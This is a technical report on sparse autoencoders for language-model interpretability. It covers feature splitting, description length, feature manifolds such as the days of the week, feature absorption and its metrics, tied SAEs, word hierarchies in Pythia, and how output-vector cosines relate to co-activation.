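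| Inputs with both features | Average active latents, unsplit | Average active latents, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The split dictionary is sparser in every row, but it gives a shorter message only in the last row. Independent features would occur together on 1% of inputs, and the split dictionary breaks even when they occur together on about 2.5%, a correlation of about 0.16. So a latent for "A and B" is worth having when the features occur together clearly more often than chance.

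The same reasoning puts a limit on width. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate the message length as at most L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active latents, B the bits for each activation, and D the width of the dictionary. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have only one active latent at a time, yet it would need about 2,000 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplied by the 7 bits that its formula adds.)

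The criterion was tested on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest had latents that resembled small fragments of digits. A dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes, gave the shortest description.

Minimising description length also leads to a different representation of hierarchies. A standard SAE represents animals and birds with a "bird" latent and a "generic animal" latent that never fire together. Sending the state of "animal" first, and the state of "bird" only if an animal is present, always takes fewer bits. If 20% of inputs contain an animal and 5% a bird, the average message shrinks from 0.896 to 0.884 bits. This arrangement never lowers the sparsity penalty, because it leaves two latents active on every bird.

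SAEs are not trained to minimise description length, though. Ayonrinde and colleagues used it to choose among finished SAEs, so their boundary shows when a latent for a combination is worth having but doesn't predict when one will appear. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the combination. They cite the dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts as an example of wasteful splitting, but those latents have distinct effects on the next token, which is some reason to keep them.

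### Features with more than one dimension

So far, this report has treated each feature as a single direction that varies only in strength, but some features may need more than one dimension. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a two-dimensional circle, so no single direction can represent where on the circle an input falls. Researchers call smooth curves and surfaces of this kind manifolds.

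Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a standard SAE must split such features. Their argument has a geometric part and a part about training. Take a circle of radius 1 and allow only one latent to fire at a time. The error at a point is the sine of its angle from the nearest output vector, so keeping every error below 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. For a feature of d dimensions and size t, with k latents allowed to fire at once and k less than d, they prove that the number of latents needed for an error of ε is at least

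C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. With three dimensions and one latent at a time, an error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many latents.

When k reaches d, the number of latents needed no longer explodes. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. Most SAEs allow far more than two latents to fire, so geometry alone does not force them to cut the circle into many pieces.

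Dalili and Mahdavi consider a dictionary that has d perpendicular latents for a d-dimensional feature. The sparsity penalty makes each active latent fire slightly too weakly, which leaves a small error of size λ in each of the d directions, for a total error of length λ√d. A single latent pointing straight at the input would leave an error of only λ. Adding a diagonal latent therefore lowers the loss, and so does adding another between that one and its neighbours. They conclude that adding latents keeps lowering the loss until they cover the feature at a spacing of about λ/t.

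Most of this saving, however, comes from the first few additional latents. If neighbouring latents share the reconstruction of the points between them, the activations on a unit circle sum to 1.27 on average with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 16, and the sum cannot fall below 1. In a dictionary of limited width, the remaining latents might be more useful for other features.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model this trade-off in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treating training as the division of a fixed number of latents among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the dictionary represents grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller, common manifolds take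 up a growing share of the latents, and the share left for new features tends to zero. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million features.

Whether an SAE keeps dividing a manifold among more latents depends on the manifold's shape. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly as the latents tiled the circle more finely. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, probably one each for the positive and negative directions of each axis. They consider the second case more realistic because features vary in intensity as well as in kind.

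The encoder is probably the reason for this early stop. A ReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one latent can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if the convex hull of its examples (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them) stays clear of the convex hull of all other examples. A short arc of a circle meets this condition. If the radius varies, the arc becomes a wedge and the other points surround its inner end, so the two hulls overlap. For example, a latent that fires when an input's component along its direction exceeds 0.9 will fire within 26° of that direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof avoids this problem because it assumes the best possible activations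 on every input, regardless of the encoder.

Zhang and colleagues also show that several latents can jointly pick out a concept that no single latent can. If a feature runs from small to large, no single latent can isolate "medium", but two latents with opposite boundaries can isolate it as the set of inputs where both fire. This fails when examples outside the concept lie within its convex hull. They therefore conclude that splitting does not always fix mixed latents, especially where a child must be separated from the rest of its parent.

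In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. They distinguish three outcomes: capture, where a small fixed group of latents fires across the whole manifold; shattering, where each latent covers its own piece; and dilution, where many partly redundant latents overlap. The SAEs mostly showed dilution, since reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions. Individual latents were still selective, with different latents responding to different days of the week. Among latents for years, some carried information about the decade, while others fired on years ending in a particular digit.

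Comparing output weights can be misleading here. If seven latents for the days of the week had output vectors spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and days three steps apart would have −0.90. The latents for Monday and Thursday would have almost opposite output vectors, although neither suppresses the other. Bhalla and colleagues tested ways to group latents by manifold for colours, days and temperature, using only three latents per concept. Cosine similarity between output vectors failed, while measures based on co-activation succeeded.

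### One continuous feature or many discrete ones

Sibling latents may be pieces of one continuous feature, split because each latent has only one output vector, or they may represent many discrete features that resemble one another and have similar effects. The difference is partly one of degree, since enough closely spaced discrete features would look continuous. But the two interpretations lead to different expectations about what happens as the dictionary grows and what lies between the siblings.

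If the features are discrete, splitting should stop once each has its own latent. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the loss on a discrete feature drops when it gets a latent and then stays flat, whereas the loss on a continuous feature can keep falling gradually. The loss of the whole SAE can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because it falls as a power of the width in both if the frequencies of discrete features follow a power law. Telling them apart would require measuring the loss on a single concept across a series of widths. An early stop is weaker evidence for discrete features than endless splitting is for a continuous one, because continuous features of varying intensity also reach a plateau.

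The boundaries between siblings on a circle may also vary between training runs. A circle can be divided anywhere, so two SAEs trained from different random starting points might place their latents at different angles and perform equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why dictionaries differ from run to run. In principle, discrete features would give the same siblings each time.

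With very fine tiling, the output vectors of neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such neighbours in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found few. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in 250 million tokens. In an SAE for the image network InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, though these may be duplicates. The Gemma results are evidence against very fine tiling in that model, but they don't rule out coarse tiling.

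Bhalla and colleagues used co-activation as a different kind of evidence. They fitted a statistical model, borrowed from physics, that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after allowing for how often each fires and for the influence of the others. Links within a group should be mostly positive in capture, negative in shattering and mixed in dilution. But negative links would also appear between latents for mutually exclusive discrete features such as "mammal" and "fish", so the sign cannot show whether the underlying feature is continuous or the latents represent separate discrete features. The order of the overlaps might, because each latent along a continuous feature should overlap mainly with its neighbours, and around a circle the last should overlap with the first.

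A more direct approach is to examine the space between siblings. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations from the average for one value towards the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of related next tokens changed smoothly. This shows that the arrangement affects the output, but it is weak evidence of a continuous feature, because small changes to a network's activations usually cause small changes in its output. Stronger evidence would be ordinary inputs that fill the gap and have intermediate meanings. Days of the week lack the intermediate values that temperatures and colours have, so they can be seven discrete features arranged on a circle.

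The base64 sub-features seem more discrete. A token either is a lone digit or is not, so an intermediate latent would have nothing to represent. The many latents for "the" in different subjects are harder to classify as discrete or continuous, because a text can be partly mathematics and partly physics.

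## How a specific detector takes over from a general one

A general latent can remain after a split but not fire on some of the inputs it seems to cover, because a more specific latent supplies its contribution there. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption. In their main example, a "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", and a latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word fires instead. Both belong to a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

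The general latent looks like a good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. The examples on which the latent fires most strongly don't include "short", so reading them wouldn't reveal the exception.

To check whether the network itself treats "short" as an exception, the researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that each learn one direction from labelled activations. The probe for S recognised "short", and Gemma could name the word's first letter. The output vector of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much along that direction as the general latent normally does.

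The researchers then tested whether the network uses this contribution. They gave Gemma prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they first removed the probe direction from the latent's output vector, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

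So the network relied on the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent's output. This is strong causal evidence, though only for one latent on one token. It also shows that the exception is in the dictionary, because the network's activation on "short" still contains the S direction.

### How silence lowers the penalty

Let w1 be the direction for the parent feature, "starts with S", and w2 the direction for the child feature, "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Since "short" always starts with S, the activation is 0, w1 or w1 + w2, never w2 alone.

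In the solution with separate latents, the parent latent has w1 as both its encoder vector and its output vector, and the child latent has w2 as both. In the absorbed solution, the parent latent's encoder vector changes to w1 − w2 and the child latent's output vector changes to w1 + w2, while the other two vectors stay the same. When both features are present, the parent latent's input is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the child latent, firing at 1, reconstructs the whole activation by itself. The table gives the activations of the parent and child latents, in that order, if the parent feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and both features occur on 10%.

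| Input | Probability | Separate latents | Absorbed | Absorbed, output vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| w1 | 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| w1 + w2 | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Average sum of activations | | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

All three versions reconstruct every input exactly, so only the sparsity penalty differs. The last column is the fairer comparison because the child's output vector, w1 + w2, has length 1.41, and most SAEs either fix output vectors at length 1 or include their length in the penalty. In that column, absorption still lowers the penalty, but by about 0.06 instead of 0.10.

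Training can also reach the absorbed solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a series of dictionaries in which the parent's encoder vector is w1 − δw2 and the child's output vector is w2 + δw1, with δ between 0 and 1. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, and the reconstruction remains exact. The average sum of activations is

p_parent alone + p_both × (2 − δ)

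which falls steadily as δ grows. With output vectors of length 1, the factor 2 − δ becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof covers only this one series of dictionaries, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's instability result supports part of the conclusion, since it rules out an optimum in which strict parents and children keep separate latents.

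Absorption can occur without a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE limits how many latents can be active at once, so absorption frees a place for another latent, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a version of the TopK SAE on artificial data with 12 features, one of which occurred only alongside another.

Absorption can also be partial. The child latent's output vector contains the two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't reconstruct them exactly if their strengths vary independently. In an experiment where the parent feature's strength varied slightly around 1, the parent latent fired weakly to correct the difference. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent at 1.27. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent switched off.

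Partial absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another experiment, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent fired at 1 when the parent feature was present alone, but at 0.67 when both features were present.

### What the weights reveal

In this example, the silencing appears in the parent latent's encoder vector, as the component −w2. The output vectors give the opposite impression. Their cosine similarity is

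w1 · (w1 + w2) / √2 ≈ 0.71

whereas with separate latents it is 0. Absorption makes the two output vectors more alike, so someone who compared only output weights would conclude that the latents agree. That is correct as far as it goes, since both latents write the parent direction. But the comparison misses the fact that one of them is silent whenever the other fires.

The exception shows up when we compare the parent's encoder vector, w1 − w2, with the child's, w2. Their cosine similarity is −0.71. The dot product of the child's output vector and the parent's encoder vector measures suppression when one latent feeds into a later one, but it doesn't reveal the exception here because (w1 + w2) · (w1 − w2) = 0.

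The output vectors of real pairs may be much less similar. In the "short" example, the cosine similarities with the probe direction are 0.12 for the specific latent and about 0.6 for the general one. If the two output vectors share only the probe direction, their cosine similarity is 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.07. This small shared component was enough for absorption because the specific latent fired strongly. A search for similar output vectors could easily miss such a pair.

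Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for latents whose encoder and output vectors differ, since absorption produces this mismatch in both parent and child. In the example above, each latent's encoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its own output vector. They also note that a mismatch can have other causes. The base64 latents' encoder vectors, for instance, distinguish between inputs, while their output vectors largely overlap.

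### Counting absorbed tokens

First letters make a convenient test because the first letter of every word is known. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues first found the main latents, using a probe restricted to a few latents at a time. They kept adding latents as long as each one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step accounts for ordinary splitting. For example, one dictionary has separate latents for capital L and lower-case l, and a word that activates either is not an exception.

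They then collected tokens that the full probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired. For each of these tokens, or a sample of 200 for letters that had more, they estimated the effect of ablating each latent. A token counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

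The researchers applied this metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B. They also trained their own SAEs on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs for Llama. Every SAE they tested showed absorption. Absorption rates rose with width and sparsity. They varied widely between letters and followed no obvious pattern by layer. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rate at about 35%.

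The metric stops working around layer 18. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where Gemma produces its answer, so ablating a latent at the original word no longer affects the output, even if absorption continues there. The metric also misses cases where several latents share the parent's contribution or the main latent still fires weakly, so the rates are probably underestimates.

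*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) adapted the metric to work at any layer and to include partial and shared absorption, then applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Absorption was higher at a width of about 65,000 latents than at about 4,000 in every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together.

Later versions of the test calculate how much each latent contributes along the probe direction instead of ablating latents. Zhang and colleagues require the absorbing latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component in that direction. They applied this criterion to 36 SAEs for Gemma. TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents had absorption rates of 22 to 32% when 20 to 40 latents were active per token, but no TopK SAE with 160 or more active latents per token exceeded 2.4%.

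However, a low rate can also have an undesirable cause. The next table shows TopK SAEs of the same width with increasing numbers of active latents. Here, a latent is specific if at least half of its activating tokens belong to a single letter, and the general latent is the one whose encoder vector best matches the letter's probe.

| | 40 active latents | 160 active latents | 640 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
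| Letter's tokens on which only a specific latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the general latent fires when a specific one does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision of the general latent | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Letters for which the general latent fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

With 640 active latents, absorption has vanished because the "general" latent is no longer selective and fires on most words for about nine different letters. ReLU SAEs had absorption rates of at most 7.8%, but in the sparsest of them the main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent made up for the rest. These SAEs had no proper letter latent for another latent to absorb. Absorption rates therefore need to be read alongside precision and recall.

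Absorption has also been measured in a type of transcoder. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports absorption scores at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from 24 to 36% for SAEs and from 19 to 53% for the transcoder. The stated spreads of 13 to 30 percentage points are too wide to show that either method is better.

### Objections to the metric

Chanin and colleagues set the metric's three thresholds by hand. Shi and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't estimate how often the metric would find absorption where there is none. Chanin and colleagues argue that the exact values matter little. For example, they expect any required lead in ablation effect between 0.5 and 3 to work about equally well.

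The cosine threshold of 0.025 is a weak test by itself. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, roughly one random direction in nine has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with any given direction. The requirement for a large and dominant ablation effect therefore has to exclude most false cases. Versions without ablation instead use the 40% rule, which measures what a latent contributes to the reconstruction but not whether the network uses it.

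A more basic objection is that the probes define the feature by a category people chose, such as "starts with S", and the network may divide words differently. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they looked, for each letter, for the most selective latent that covered most of the words starting with it. Only 5% of these latents matched the letter closely. The others often also fired on words with the letter near the start but not first, especially in second place. "The letter is near the start" describes them better, though still imperfectly. Some latents also missed non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and no other latent absorbed these words. The network itself represented the first letters of these words only weakly.

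This matters less for the absorption rate than it might seem, because the metric includes only tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues also measured absorption without probes, as the share of a letter's tokens on which a specific latent fired and the main ones did not. Across their TopK SAEs, this share had a correlation of 0.993 with the probe-based rate when they also chose the main latents without probes. So the result doesn't depend on the exact probe direction, but both measures still use human labels for first letters.

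Most of the evidence also concerns spelling, though Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to families of concepts in GPT-2, with the same thresholds of 0.025 and 40%. Applying the metric to dictionaries for artificial data, where the true features are known, would also be a useful check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) did this for other SAEBench scores and found that one of them ranked better SAEs below worse ones at some settings. Shi and colleagues point out that the audit did not include absorption.

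### Why the general latent stays silent

In the two-feature example, the child feature pushes the parent latent's input down to zero. Zhang and colleagues examined whether trained dictionaries work this way by looking at tokens where a specific latent fired and the general one did not. In a TopK SAE, the general latent may not fire either because its input is not positive or because its input is positive but too small to rank among the K largest.

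Usually the second reason applied, and stronger latents had taken the available places. With K = 20, the general latent's input was positive on 85 to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent, so the encoder had mostly not switched it off.

This is competition, but the general and specific latents are not competing for a single place. When K was 80 or more, the general latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so removing the specific latent would let in the latent just below the cut-off and usually leave the general latent far down the list.

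In a ReLU SAE, a latent is silent only when its input is zero or less, so the encoder must account for the silence. But Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder vectors of general and specific latents were nearly perpendicular, not strongly opposed as in the example. Both can be true if the specific feature is strong. Suppose the activation on "short" is w1 + 5w2. An encoder vector of w1 − 0.2w2 then gives 1 − 1 = 0, although its cosine similarity with w2 is only about −0.2. With a negative bias, the encoder vector would need an even smaller negative w2 component. A strongly negative cosine similarity between encoder vectors can therefore suggest absorption, but absorption can also occur without it.

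### Tying the encoder to the output

The absorbed solution requires the parent latent to detect one direction, w1 − w2, and write another, w1. A tied SAE cannot do this because it uses the same vector for both. If the parent latent wrote w1 − w2 whenever the parent feature occurred alone, the reconstruction would be wrong.

Tying removed absorption in small experiments on artificial data. With four perpendicular features, one of which occurred only alongside another, an ordinary SAE showed absorption and a tied SAE recovered all four features. The tied SAE also recovered the feature directions when ten features shared nine dimensions, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect. Having more latents than features caused no problem either, and the extra latents stopped activating.

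Tied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B nevertheless showed absorption or something close to it. A likely reason is that real dictionaries have fewer latents than the network has features. In an experiment with 20 features and five latents, two child features had their own latents but their parent did not. Each child latent's vector included part of the parent's direction and a negative component along the other child's direction.

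A small calculation shows how these components can balance. Let A and B be the directions of the two children and P that of the parent, all perpendicular and of length 1. If the latents have the vectors A + 0.4P − 0.08B and B + 0.4P − 0.08A, their dot product is

−0.08 + 0.16 − 0.08 = 0

The shared parent component would make the vectors similar, but the negative components cancel this effect exactly. The latents' vectors were also perpendicular in the experiment. Two latents can therefore represent related features even when their cosine similarity is zero. The negative components probably compensate for inputs that contain both children, where the two latents together would otherwise add too much of the parent. They don't imply that the children oppose each other in the network.

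The Gemma result came without absorption rates. It shows that tying isn't a complete solution, but not how much it helps.

### Families of words in Pythia

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families of words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Each family is a hierarchy, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". In the first-letter experiments, absorption means that a specific latent takes over from the general one. *HiPACE* uses the word differently, for cases where the specific latents disappear and a general one represents the whole family.

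Their theory compares the cost of the two representations. Each child has the direction v + αr_i, where v is the parent direction they share, r_i is what distinguishes that child, and α sets how much the children differ. Suppose k children are present and the penalty is λ per active latent. Separate child latents cost λk and leave no error. A single parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

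λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. Families whose members differ little should therefore merge at a lower penalty. A direct comparison of losses in 30 artificial settings agreed closely with the formula, but this mainly checks the algebra. In a more informative test on trained TopK SAEs, the predicted transition was within one step of the correct sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases.

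In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers measured how much more closely the dictionary's output vectors matched a family's parent direction than its child directions. The theory predicts that this gap shrinks as the family's threshold rises. Across 50 families, the rank correlation between gap and threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. When the researchers applied the procedure to new families without changing it, the correlations were −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 families at layer 11.

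They also replaced the true children with children from other families, and none of the 500 random versions gave a correlation as strong (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws). This is good evidence that the output vectors reflect real word families. However, the random families also differed from the real ones in other ways, such as word frequency and the similarity of the words themselves.

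The study's original test failed. Before the experiment, the researchers committed to measuring the share of a family's words on which the same latent fired most strongly. They required this share to have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold, but found +0.41. They traced this largely to family size, because the most common top latent tends to have a larger share in a small family. Repeating the test on the MLP layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m gave +0.12 and +0.49.

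The researchers developed the output-vector measure only after this failure, and chose a different version for each layer. The layer 6 version did no better than random families at layer 11 (p = 0.108). Testing on new families guards against a measure that fits only the first 50, but the theory didn't predict which measure would succeed. The successful measure also ignores firing, so it can't show that a latent fails to fire on inputs it should detect.

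Finally, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added family directions to the residual stream at layer 6. The parent direction raised the parent category's score relative to alternatives by a median of 0.052, the reversed direction lowered it by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. But the child directions raised the parent category's score by the same 0.052. The network responds to something that parent and child directions share, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

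## What the angle between two output vectors shows

Researchers can calculate the cosine similarity of two output vectors from the weights alone. When both detectors fire, a positive cosine means that each adds to what the other writes, and a negative cosine means that each partly undoes it. If the cosine is zero, neither detector changes the stream along the other's direction. The cosine doesn't show how often both detectors fire on the same input.

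### How much two outputs cancel

Suppose two latents have the output vectors (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.8. If both latents fire at strength 1, their outputs sum to (0.2, 0.6). The second latent cancels 80% of the first's output along (1, 0) and adds 0.6 in a perpendicular direction. The squared length of the sum is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. It would be 2 if the vectors were perpendicular and 3.6 if their cosine similarity were +0.8. If only one latent fires, nothing cancels and the squared length is 1.

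Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give the general rule. If z_j is the activation of latent j, its output vector d_j has length 1, and E stands for the average over inputs, then

E‖Σ_j z_j d_j‖² = Σ_j E[z_j²] + 2 Σ_{j<k} E[z_j z_k] cos(d_j, d_k)

The energy of a latent is its average squared activation, E[z_j²]. The co-activation of two latents is the average product of their activations, E[z_j z_k]. The average squared size of the summed output equals the sum of the energies plus, for every pair, twice the co-activation times the cosine of the angle between their output vectors. If two latents never fire together, their co-activation is zero, so their cosine has no effect on the total.

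The next table shows the formula applied to two latents whose output vectors have a cosine of −0.8. Each latent fires at strength 1 on 10% of tokens.

| Tokens on which both fire | Separate energies | Co-activation term | Energy of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.2 | −0.016 | 0.184 |
| 5% | 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 |

If the two latents fired independently, they would fire together on 1% of tokens and lose only 8% of their combined energy, even if their output vectors were strongly opposed.

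When a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, its output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so small cosines of either sign are unavoidable. For m vectors in n dimensions, the average squared cosine between different vectors is at least (m − n) / (n(m − 1)). With 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, this gives a typical cosine of about 0.02 in size, so a cosine of −0.02 isn't evidence that two latents are related.

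Only a small group of sibling latents can all write vectors that strongly oppose one another. The average pairwise cosine among m unit vectors can't fall below −1/(m − 1), because the squared length of their sum would otherwise be negative. Two vectors can reach −1, but three can average no less than −0.5 and ten no less than −0.11. If two latents' vectors are both nearly opposite to a third, they must point in nearly the same direction.

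### Direction and activation can vary independently

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that neither the cosine of two latents' output vectors nor the latents' co-activation determines the other. In the first, all activation vectors lie along a single direction and vary only in strength. One latent reconstructs vectors with strength up to 2, and another reconstructs stronger ones. The two latents have identical output vectors but never fire together. In the second, every activation vector contains two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, with one latent for each. These latents always fire together at the same strength, although the cosine of their output vectors is zero.

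Both dictionaries reconstruct their data exactly, but SAE training is unlikely to produce either. The first needs a latent that fires more strongly as the input grows and then switches off above 2, which a ReLU latent cannot do. In the second, using a single diagonal latent instead would lower the sparsity penalty. The examples show what is possible, but they provide little evidence about how closely angle and co-activation are related in trained dictionaries.

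### From output vectors to effects

To compare what two latents do to the model's output, Suvorikova and colleagues remove each latent's contribution in turn and record the change. If F is the map from the activation vector x to the output, such as the logits, removing latent j changes the output by

Δ_j = F(x − z_j d_j) − F(x)

The causal similarity of two latents is the average dot product of their changes, divided by √(E‖Δ_j‖² E‖Δ_k‖²) so that it lies between −1 and 1. If F is a fixed linear map with matrix J, possibly plus a constant, then Δ_j is simply −z_j J d_j, and the causal similarity splits into two factors:

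causal similarity = ρ × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

Here ρ is the co-activation divided by √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²]), so it lies between 0 and 1. The other factor is the cosine measured in output space. If an SAE reads the residual stream after the last layer and the scaling in layer normalisation stays fixed, J d_j contains latent j's logit weights.

Causal similarity therefore never exceeds ρ in size. Two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if one raises exactly the tokens that the other lowers. A value of zero may mean either that their effects are unrelated or that they never fire on the same input.

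The cosine in output space can differ greatly from the cosine between the output vectors, because J may map some directions to zero. Suppose two output vectors point along u + εv and u − εv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between the output vectors is then (1 − ε²) / (1 + ε²).

| ε | Cosine of the output vectors | Cosine of the effects if the output ignores u | Cosine of the effects if the output ignores v |
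|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |

Perpendicular output vectors can therefore have identical or exactly opposite effects, depending on what the rest of the network uses. Suvorikova and colleagues use the case of small ε to prove that nearly parallel vectors can have opposite effects, but those effects would be weak. At ε = 0.1, only about a tenth of each vector's length contributes to the output if the output does not depend on u.

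For logits, adding the same constant to all of a latent's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change its cosine with another latent. In a vocabulary of two tokens, suppose one latent has logit weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, but they have opposite effects on the probabilities, because raising one token's logit is equivalent to lowering the other's. Subtracting each latent's average weight gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1. In a large vocabulary, two latents that each raise a different single token remain almost perpendicular after the subtraction. Subtracting the average makes more difference when a latent's weights share a large offset.

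Absorption makes the output vectors of a general and a specific latent have a positive cosine, and it can also reverse the apparent sign of the specific feature's effect. Suppose the general feature's direction raises some score by 1 and the specific feature's direction lowers it by 1. If the general feature is twice as strong on the relevant inputs, the absorbing latent writes the specific direction plus twice the general one, scaled to length 1. This changes the score by (−1 + 2)/√5, or about +0.45. Someone reading the latent's output weight would wrongly conclude that the specific feature raises the score.

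When later layers are not linear, the factorisation holds only to first order, with J as the local derivative of F, and only if J is the same on every input. The approximation can fail badly. For example, F(x) = x + Kx³ has slope 1 at x = 0 for every K. Removing a latent that contributes 1 to x moves x from 0 to −1, which changes the output by −1 − K, whereas the linear approximation gives −1.

### Dense latents and their opposites

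The clearest cases of opposite output vectors in real dictionaries come from dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these latents were by-products of training, since an SAE should find features that are usually absent. Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues examined them in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent i, with encoder vector e_i, they computed an antipodality score:

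s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to exceed 0.9 in absolute value. Sun and colleagues found that scores came close to 1 only when both cosines were near −1, although duplicate latents, with both cosines near 1, would also score highly. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and scores generally rose with firing frequency. The same trend appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma.

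The encoder half of the score matters because it affects whether the two latents can fire together. If their encoder vectors are e and −e, their inputs before the ReLU are e · x + b₁ and −e · x + b₂. These add up to b₁ + b₂, so both can be positive only if b₁ + b₂ is positive. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite partner with which they never co-occur. The co-activation term for such a pair is zero, so their outputs don't cancel even though their output vectors are nearly opposite.

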